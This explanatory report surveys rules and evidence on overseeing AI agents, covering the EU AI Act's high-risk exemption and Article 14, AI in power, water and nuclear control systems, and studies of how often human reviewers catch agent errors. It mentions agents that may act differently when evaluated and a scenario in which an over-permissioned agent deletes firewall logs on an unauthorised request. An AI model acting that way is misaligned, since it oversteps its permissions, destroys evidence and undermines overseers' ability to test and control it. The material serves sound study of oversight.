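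### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed purpose if the provider intends it only to do one of the following:

- Perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- Improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- Detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them.
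- Prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form. Authorities that disagree with a provider's assessment can order it to comply, and they can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

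A system with a listed purpose can never use the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's health, finances, reliability or other characteristics. Simply grouping applicants by age doesn't necessarily count.

### An agent that prepares files for an official

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent to prepare claims for sickness benefit, and an official makes every decision. The Commission's examples suggest the following answers if each task were a separate system:

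| What the agent does | Exempt? |
|---|---|
| Translates and indexes the documents | Yes |
| Returns incomplete forms to claimants | Yes |
| Summarises medical reports | Yes, if the official must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" | No |
| Answers the official's legal questions about this claim | No |
| Flags possible fraud | No |
| Recommends approval or refusal | No |

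The second and third answers are too generous. If the agent wrongly treats a form as incomplete, the claimant could miss a deadline. A summary can leave out the one test result that supports the claim, and a busy official may read only the summary. Canada's directive, by contrast, covers the summaries that Veterans Affairs Canada uses in disability claims.

The exemption is much harder to use when one agent does several of these tasks. The European Commission treats linked parts as a single system if together they materially influence a decision, and it specifically includes agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that translated documents, summarised them and flagged fraud would therefore be high-risk as a whole. A translation tool could remain exempt only if it was separate and its output didn't materially influence how the official examined the claim.

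This rule stops a provider from dividing a high-risk agent into harmless-looking pieces, but it doesn't fully address agents choosing their own steps. The provider must assess the system before launch, based on the agent's intended tasks. Once in use, an agent told to "get this file ready" might put the most convincing medical report first, or leave out one it considers irrelevant. Either choice would mean evaluating evidence, which goes beyond preparing the file.

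A provider that wants the exemption should therefore set limits in advance, such as fixing the document order and preventing the agent from hiding files. Without these limits, an agent with such a broad instruction should count as high-risk from the start, especially since the Commission wants authorities to interpret the exemption narrowly.

### What Article 14 requires

The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both.

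The system must allow the people in charge of it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it safely with a button or something similar.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the Act's preamble adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they can't override.

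Under the requirements listed above, a person must supervise the system but doesn't have to approve each output before it takes effect. A lender could let a system refuse 1,000 loan applications a day with one employee watching the refusal rate and able to stop the software. The employee must be able to reverse a refusal, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read it before the applicant receives it. Article 22 of the GDPR may separately restrict this arrangement.

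This is reasonable because Article 14 has to work both for a loan application, which can wait a day for approval, and for a system that monitors water pressure, which can't. But it also makes the article a weak safeguard for actions that nobody can undo, such as many payments.

Stopping an agent safely can also be difficult. If an agent has ended a man's childcare subsidy but hasn't yet filed his claim for unemployment benefit, halting it then leaves him with neither. The provider would need to design the agent to finish or undo the task before it stops.

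Article 14 requires human approval before an organisation acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face on a security camera and one in a database. At least two competent people must separately verify the match, though they may make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred photograph.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, because a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

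### Agents that move money

The Act's definition of AI covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", but a higher level doesn't make a system high-risk. Autonomy affects how much oversight Article 14 requires, and only for systems that are already high-risk.

Payments and trading aren't on the list. If an insurer let its treasury agent send €3 million to a reinsurer without anyone's approval, the agent wouldn't be high-risk. But a model would be high-risk if it used someone's income and payment history to estimate whether they will repay a €500 loan, even though it takes no action. The Commission's draft also excludes systems that decide only whether to lend people money to trade with, because the Commission doesn't consider such loans essential.

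Whether an agent counts as high-risk can depend on how its provider advertises it. The European Commission would treat an agent as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses. A general office assistant could therefore have to meet the high-risk duties when an agent sold only for making payments would not, even if the payment agent controlled much more money.

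A business that buys a general agent and puts it to a listed use can become responsible for the provider's duties. That closes part of the gap, but authorities still have to establish what someone intended. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) argues that this focus on intention makes it very difficult to classify any election tools as high-risk.

### Arguments for keeping the list

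The omission matters less where other laws apply. RTS 6 already requires trading algorithms to have preset limits and a stop switch, and these requirements are more specific than anything in Article 14. Protection is weaker for payments, because the EU's customer authentication rules may exempt a company's treasury agent.

The Act also sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which most agents run on. Since August 2025, these developers have had to document their models, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. This may make agents safer in general, but a developer won't necessarily know that an insurer has connected the model to a bank account, and can't set the insurer's payment limits.

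The best argument for regulating by listed use is that autonomy is a poor measure of harm. A credit score takes no action, but it can keep thousands of people from getting a mortgage. Companies can also disguise a system's autonomy much more easily than they can change its purpose. If the high-risk duties applied only to systems that acted without approval, companies could avoid them by adding a "confirm" button that staff always clicked.

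These are good reasons to keep the list, but they don't justify leaving powerful agents off it. The EU could add a second test based on what a system can do without approval, such as sending more than a set amount of money or permanently deleting records. This test would make a treasury agent high-risk because of its permissions, without changing the status of systems already listed for their purpose, such as credit scoring.

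A smaller change wouldn't need a new law. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses within the eight existing areas if they are as risky as those already listed. Autonomy is one of the factors it must consider. Payments might fit under essential services, since the draft already counts payment services as essential when it discusses credit. Trading would be harder to add, because the draft says buying shares isn't essential.

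### The postponement and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety parts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

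The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery out of the second group, so most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery.

Most systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agent launched in early 2027 could therefore run for more than three years without the oversight that Article 14 requires. How long systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat replacing an agent's underlying AI model as a significant change, because companies replace these models often.

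Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the harmonised technical standards not being ready. These standards turn the Act's general duties into detailed specifications, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. The Commission's guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but the draft didn't come out until 19 May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the late guidelines helped speed the postponement through, and that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

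The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The Commission also plans guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves, including risk management, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Until the standards are published, providers have to work out what counts as effective oversight of an agent, including whether one employee can supervise 50 agents at once.

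## Power, water and nuclear plants: limits on AI in control systems

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks, the switches on a power grid or the cooling system of a reactor. The EU AI Act lists some safety components of this equipment as high-risk, but the duties this triggers don't apply yet. The binding limits on AI come mostly from older rules on safety, staffing and cyber security, which weren't written for AI. The official advice on AI agents in this sector is voluntary.

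### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong payment

A bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment or else compensate the customer, but compensation is a poor remedy for an explosion or a contaminated water supply. If software in a waterworks adds too little chlorine, bacteria may reach thousands of homes before anyone falls ill.

Whether an action is dangerous can also depend on what the equipment is doing. Closing a valve may be harmless when a pump is off but burst a pipe when the pump is running. A payment limit compares two numbers, but a limit on closing the valve has to account for whether the pump is running. Engineers call this kind of preset limit an interlock.

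A stop switch is also harder to design for these plants than for a trading algorithm. Halting the algorithm usually limits the loss, but halting the pumps that cool a reactor could cause an accident. The switch has to bring the equipment to a safe state or hand control to something else that can.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in control systems

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) as joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany and the UK. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, passed the guidance on to its members the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

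Under the guidance's four principles, operators of critical infrastructure should understand the risks of AI, check whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies are more comfortable with simpler predictive models, some of which already run on industrial controllers to detect faults or balance loads. They say that language models and agents typically work in a company's office systems, on data exported from the plant.

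CISA and its partners also prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. An agent misled by a hacker could then give bad advice, but it couldn't open a valve, however much autonomy it had.

The agencies' advice to human operators depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, engineers can put them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it changes the control logic, the operator should require a person to step in at a safety threshold or in response to a reading from another sensor. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices them.

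Operators should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch. Manual control only works as a fallback if staff still know how to run the plant, and they may lose that skill if the AI does the work every day. The agencies therefore recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses.

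The evidence standard is weaker. In a fictional example, a company considers an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The company's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. False alarms must be "rare", but the example sets no maximum rate for them or for missed failures. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, although missing a failure could be much worse.

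The guidance sensibly tells operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 machines a month and two are about to fail. If it flags both and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about ten of its 12 warnings are false. After investigating those ten, staff may be slower to respond to the next warning.

### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US followed with guidance on agents in May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies also acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

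Even an agent with a routine task can do serious damage if it has too many permissions. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent wide access to its computers so that it can install security updates. This includes access to the firewall logs, which the agent doesn't need for installing updates. Someone outside the privileged IT team tells it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, which destroys evidence that investigators might need after an attack.

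The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions. An agent shouldn't be able to extend its own permissions. The company should also check authorisation at each request, because a permission may stop being reasonable after launch.

High-impact actions, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, need prior approval from a person. The company should classify actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the system's designers or operators must decide which ones need approval. The agent should not make that decision, because an agent that misjudges an action could also misjudge whether it needs approval.

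The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. As with AI monitors in banking, agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake.

Companies can release an agent in stages and evaluate it continuously to decide whether to extend or withdraw its autonomy. The agencies set no pass mark. They say testing is difficult because agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and small changes in wording can alter the results. They advise companies to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until methods improve. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentioned live monitoring and ways to halt an agent where necessary.

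For a waterworks, this advice would allow an agent to draft a maintenance schedule but not to change the chlorine dose. Tasks between these two are harder to classify. Ordering spare parts, for example, seems low-risk, but an agent could wrongly decide that a backup pump doesn't need any.

### Independent protection under IEC 61508

Industrial engineers limited what they trusted software to do long before these guidelines. Their main standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on electronic systems responding correctly. Other standards adapt IEC 61508 to particular industries.

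IEC 61508 treats the system that runs a process separately from the system that prevents an accident. For example, a controller might keep the pressure in a tank at the right level by adjusting a heater. A protection system with its own sensor would cut the power to the heater if the pressure rose too high. It can do this without diagnosing the controller's fault.

A company can choose not to build the controller to the standard's safety requirements. But it then can't claim that the controller averages less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and it must keep the protection system separate from the controller and independent of it.

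This arrangement suits AI well because the plant's safety needn't depend on proving that the AI is nearly perfect. If an AI controller makes a dangerous mistake once a year, and the protection system fails one in every 1,000 times it is needed, an accident would happen about once in 1,000 years on average.

The calculation works only if the two systems are independent. If both rely on the same pressure sensor and it breaks, they may fail together. They may also fail together if an AI agent can change the protection system's settings, so an agent that runs the heater should not have permission to change the pressure at which the power cuts out.

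### How long it takes to prove a failure rate

The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives each level's limit for safety systems that work continuously, and how long one unit would have to run without a dangerous failure to support that limit with 95% confidence. The last two columns use the same 3/*n* rule as for Utah's prescription trial, with hours in place of reviews.

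| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

Supporting even the weakest level with operating experience from a single unit would take 34 years. One dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

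Running many units at once is faster, provided they have the same software and face similar conditions. But, as with Utah's reviews, hours from an old version may be weak evidence of how an updated one will perform. If a company replaces its AI model every six months, one unit can run for only about 4,380 hours on each version. If it runs that long without any failures, the result supports a claim of no more than one dangerous failure in 1,460 hours, or about two months. The company would need 69 units to reach 300,000 hours before the next update.

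Conventional safety software avoids this problem because IEC 61508 doesn't rely on operating hours alone. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard treats its errors as design faults and specifies methods for preventing and finding them. Developers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code and test whether the code meets it. These steps are much harder for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

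The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about AI. In a table of software design techniques, it makes no recommendation for or against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and recommends against it at the three higher levels. A developer could use the technique at those higher levels but would have to justify it to the safety assessor. The table doesn't cover AI controllers outside the safety system. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses ways to combine AI with functional safety, including conventional backup systems, but sets no requirements.

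### How three nuclear regulators grade AI

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC) reached similar conclusions in September 2024. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) grades AI by how much its failure could affect safety or security and by how autonomous it is. The combination produces four regions:

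| | AI helps a person decide | AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: most freedom to deploy it | Region 2: less time to step in, so upkeep matters more |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: thorough checks before anyone uses the output | Region 4: the AI must work properly, or sturdier systems must limit the harm |

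An AI tool that helps design a safety system would be in region 3. An engineer has time to check its work, but a missed mistake could affect every reactor built to that design. AI that optimises a reactor's control or protection would be in region 4. A person might be able to check its output in principle, but too late to affect the outcome.

The horizontal axis therefore measures whether a person has time to verify the output, which is more useful to know than whether they nominally approve it. A control room that gave an operator two seconds to approve each command would belong on the right of the table.

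The vertical axis is harder to apply because an apparently minor system can affect safety indirectly. In the paper's example, AI analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbines and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then stop unexpectedly more often, causing more reactor shutdowns. The protection system may work every time, but each shutdown is another chance for it to fail.

The CNSC, ONR and NRC found no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and they doubted that testing alone could give significant assurance of safety. They suggested using the simplest technology that will do the job, and getting reliability from the design of the whole plant. For example, a conventional system could restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range.

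They are also cautious about relying on operators to catch mistakes. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional controls and recognise when one isn't working as expected, but they can't do this with a neural network. They may distrust the AI and second-guess good decisions, or trust it too much, which is known as automation bias.

The regulators think AI could be justified in some hazardous jobs, such as taking over work with radioactive material inside a sealed glove box. If the risk of the AI damaging the box is negligible, that risk may be worth accepting to reduce workers' exposure to radiation. But they think it would be very hard to justify relying on AI where a failure could have the most serious consequences.

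The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and if one of the three regulators approved a system, the others wouldn't have to accept it.

### What US reactor rules allow

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in 2024 and concluded that they could generally accommodate AI, though some areas needed clarification. Uses in operating plants have been modest. Diablo Canyon in California, for example, introduced generative AI in 2024 to search technical documents. This use would fall in region 1 if staff checked the results.

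Part 53, a new set of binding rules for reactor licences, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Action Forum (2026), a think tank. Companies can choose it instead of the older licensing rules. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the online text of the regulation, a plant may generally let only licensed operators manipulate the reactor's controls. The rule was written about people and has no provision for AI agents. On the most natural reading, an agent couldn't take an operator's place, although the plant's approved design could still include automatic controls.

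Part 53 also lets a reactor adjust its output to match demand from the grid, a practice called load following. At least one of three things must be able to reject an unsafe demand immediately: a protection system with extra-cautious settings, an automated control system, or a licensed operator. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each change in power. If an AI agent at a grid company sent the demands, the reactor could follow the safe ones and reject the rest.

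The NRC requires less of people at nuclear plants whose design protects the public without human action, and it allows operators there to work under a general licence. For a plant to qualify under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, the company must show that the plant's safety features will work without manual help and that no credible human error can disable them.

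This is a good criterion for autonomy because it depends on the physical design of the plant, not on confidence in whoever is running it. A careless operator is less dangerous at a reactor that cools itself when every pump stops, and a faulty AI probably is too. But the rule refers to human errors, and an AI agent might make a long series of changes that no person would have the patience to make. The company should have to analyse those separately.

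NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) goes further for microreactors, proposing a faster licensing route called Part 57. Microreactors range from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts and could supply remote communities or military bases. According to Power Magazine, Part 57 would make remote and autonomous operation possible and could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors.

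According to NRC slides, a reactor would qualify based on design features, including how it controls its power level. Parts 53 and 57 also limit the radiation dose from an accident to 1 rem, about the same as a CT scan, according to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era*. These criteria limit the harm one reactor can do but are less informative about a fleet, where one bad software update could affect every reactor at once and leave a single operator with twenty alarms.

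Part 57 was still a proposal in late October 2026, although an executive order had set 23 November as the deadline for its final version. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported in late October that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order.

### Running the power grid

Grid operators already divide decisions between people and machines according to how quickly they must be made. When a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay disconnects the line in a fraction of a second. Software adjusts power stations' output every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance. People handle slower decisions, such as which lines to take out of service for repairs.

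In the US, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards, which federal regulators approve and can enforce with fines of more than $1 million a day. Companies must staff their main real-time control desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate. An AI can't hold one, so it can't replace these operators. But the standards set no specific limit on AI, and a certified operator could follow an AI's recommendations throughout a shift.

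The time available for a person to review an AI's recommendation can vary greatly between grid emergencies. In February 2021, operators in Texas ordered power cuts to millions of homes when, by their own estimate, the grid was less than five minutes from collapse. A person could have briefly reviewed a recommendation in that time. In April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute of the first large losses of generation. That was too little time for prior approval to be useful, and only automatic protection or better preparation could have helped.

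NERC's cyber security standards also restrict software updates. Companies must authorise and document changes to the approved software on important control systems, and on the most critical ones they must normally test the changes first. This would make it difficult for these systems to use an AI model that its supplier updates without notice.

Under China's binding rules for power control systems, revised effective January 2025, networks that control equipment must be separate from office networks. Grid companies must put certified one-way devices between the two. The rules don't set a level of autonomy for AI, but they make it hard for an agent on the office network to command grid equipment directly. CISA and its partners recommend a similar architecture in voluntary guidance.

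### Which of these texts are binding

| Text | Specific limits on AI? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 guidance on AI in control systems | Yes | No |
| 2026 guidance on AI agents | Yes | No |
| IEC 61508 | Only on AI that corrects faults | Where a law, licence or contract requires it |
| Joint paper by three nuclear regulators | No, only principles | No |
| US reactor rules, Part 53 | Not in its staffing rules | Yes, for plants licensed under it |
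| US microreactor rules, Part 57 | Would allow autonomous operation | Not while a proposal |
| NERC reliability standards | No | Yes |
| China's rules for power control systems | No | Yes |

The voluntary texts may still matter after an accident. Britain's safety regulator, for example, treats IEC 61508 as a benchmark for good practice, so a company that ignored it might have to explain why its own approach was as safe.

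Nuclear plants face the strictest evidence standard because the company has to convince the regulator before it starts operating. A waterworks may need only its own managers' approval to connect an AI agent to its pumps.

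## How often human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Most of the rules on AI agents depend at some point on a person noticing that the software is wrong. Cigna's doctors and Citigroup's trader barely looked at what they approved, but two notorious cases don't show how often people usually catch errors. In recent experiments, the share of errors people caught ranged from about one in seven to about two in three.

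### Approving an agent's actions

The largest experiment involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more requests.

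The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users were three times as careful as the testers, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which tested whether they would stop an agent from going beyond its task. Participants in the ordinary approval group caught about 60% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, letting through 96 of 238. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, participants who wrote their own rules for what the agent could do blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the ordinary approval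 group.

Subtle errors are harder to catch than dangerous commands. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore can't find the missed errors by asking reviewers how sure they are.

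### What users do in practice

Outside experiments, many people stop approving individual actions as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or someone stops it. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of caught errors. Users most often interrupted to give missing context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The interruption rate also doesn't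 count errors that users missed.

Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work. Some users who rejected plans probably just wanted a different approach. Still, people seem more willing to think about a single plan than about each command in a long series.

Reviewers of open-source software show a similar trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, with 11,429 reviews in all. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents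 may have improved, though, and the researchers didn't measure code quality directly.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

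*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. This is a problem for companies that release an agent in stages and treat a long run of approvals as evidence that it should have more autonomy.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

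In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them, or 65%. The sources made a large difference:

| Physician's view of the AI's sources | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some of the gap may come from questions where the wrong answer was more convincing regardless of its sources. But the result raises a concern about the FDA's exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis of its advice, because seeing that basis helps doctors accept good advice but may also make bad advice more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

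*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how time pressure affects pathology experts' use of AI advice. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement 38 times, and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one 29 times. The 38 cases are 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so this figure isn't comparable with the dermatology results. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

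### The hiring and lending experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

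The researchers randomly varied the help the professionals received. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They had slightly favoured women when deciding without AI, but their choices disadvantaged women and Italians when they used the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

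The professionals often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of good oversight, because reviewers may be rejecting sound recommendations.

In follow-up interviews, the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An instruction such as "override the AI if it marks down an applicant for nationality" would be easier to follow than a general duty to stay alert.

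### Loss of skill after routine use

The main evidence on whether routine AI use erodes people's skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

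The drop is worrying, but the study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the season could explain part of it. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of procedures before they had AI and 30.0% after the researchers took it away.

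The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors for longer, but it had fewer of them, and some of the less experienced ones did few procedures in the last phase. Together the two studies leave the size of the risk unclear, so a power or water company that relies on manual control as a fallback should occasionally test its staff without the AI.

### How much work review takes

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 1% are wrong, it makes ten errors a day. Reviewers who check every action and catch 60% of the errors, about the rate in the overreach experiment, would stop six and miss four. At 30 seconds per action, the review would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. If the reviewers did as well as Anthropic's testers, they would miss between eight and nine of the ten errors.

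The reviewers could instead check only the riskiest tenth of the actions, and the result depends on how many of the errors are in that tenth. The second and third rows below show the result if software ranks the actions well enough to put 80% of the errors there. The fourth row shows the result if the ranking is useless and the errors are spread evenly.

| Actions reviewed | Errors among them | Time per action | Catch rate | Errors missed per day | Total time |
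|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 30 seconds | 60% | 4 | 8 h 20 min |
| Riskiest 100, good ranking | 8 | 30 seconds | 60% | 5.2 | 50 min |
| Riskiest 100, good ranking | 8 | 5 minutes | 90% | 2.8 | 8 h 20 min |
| "Riskiest" 100, useless ranking | 1 | 30 seconds | 60% | 9.4 | 50 min |

With a good ranking, the reviewers miss about one more error a day but save nine-tenths of the time. If they spend the saved time on the same 100 actions, and this raises their catch rate to an assumed 90%, they miss fewer errors than when they checked everything. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

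Ranking cases well by their risk of error matters as much as the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other to reach the same reliability target of 76%, presumably because the second was better at identifying its likely errors.

A company could also rank actions by how much harm they could do, which would miss more errors, but mostly minor ones. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its business customers' agent actions were irreversible, few enough for a person to study each one closely. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share would be much higher for an agent that makes payments.

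Reviewers also reject some correct actions. If they reject 2% of the 990 correct actions, they block about 20 to catch six errors.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. For example, a welfare office might hesitate to buy software that wrongly flags a third of honest claimants for fraud. If the rules require an official to confirm each flag, the office can buy it anyway, say that a person makes the decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

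Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could review the plan before the agency went ahead.

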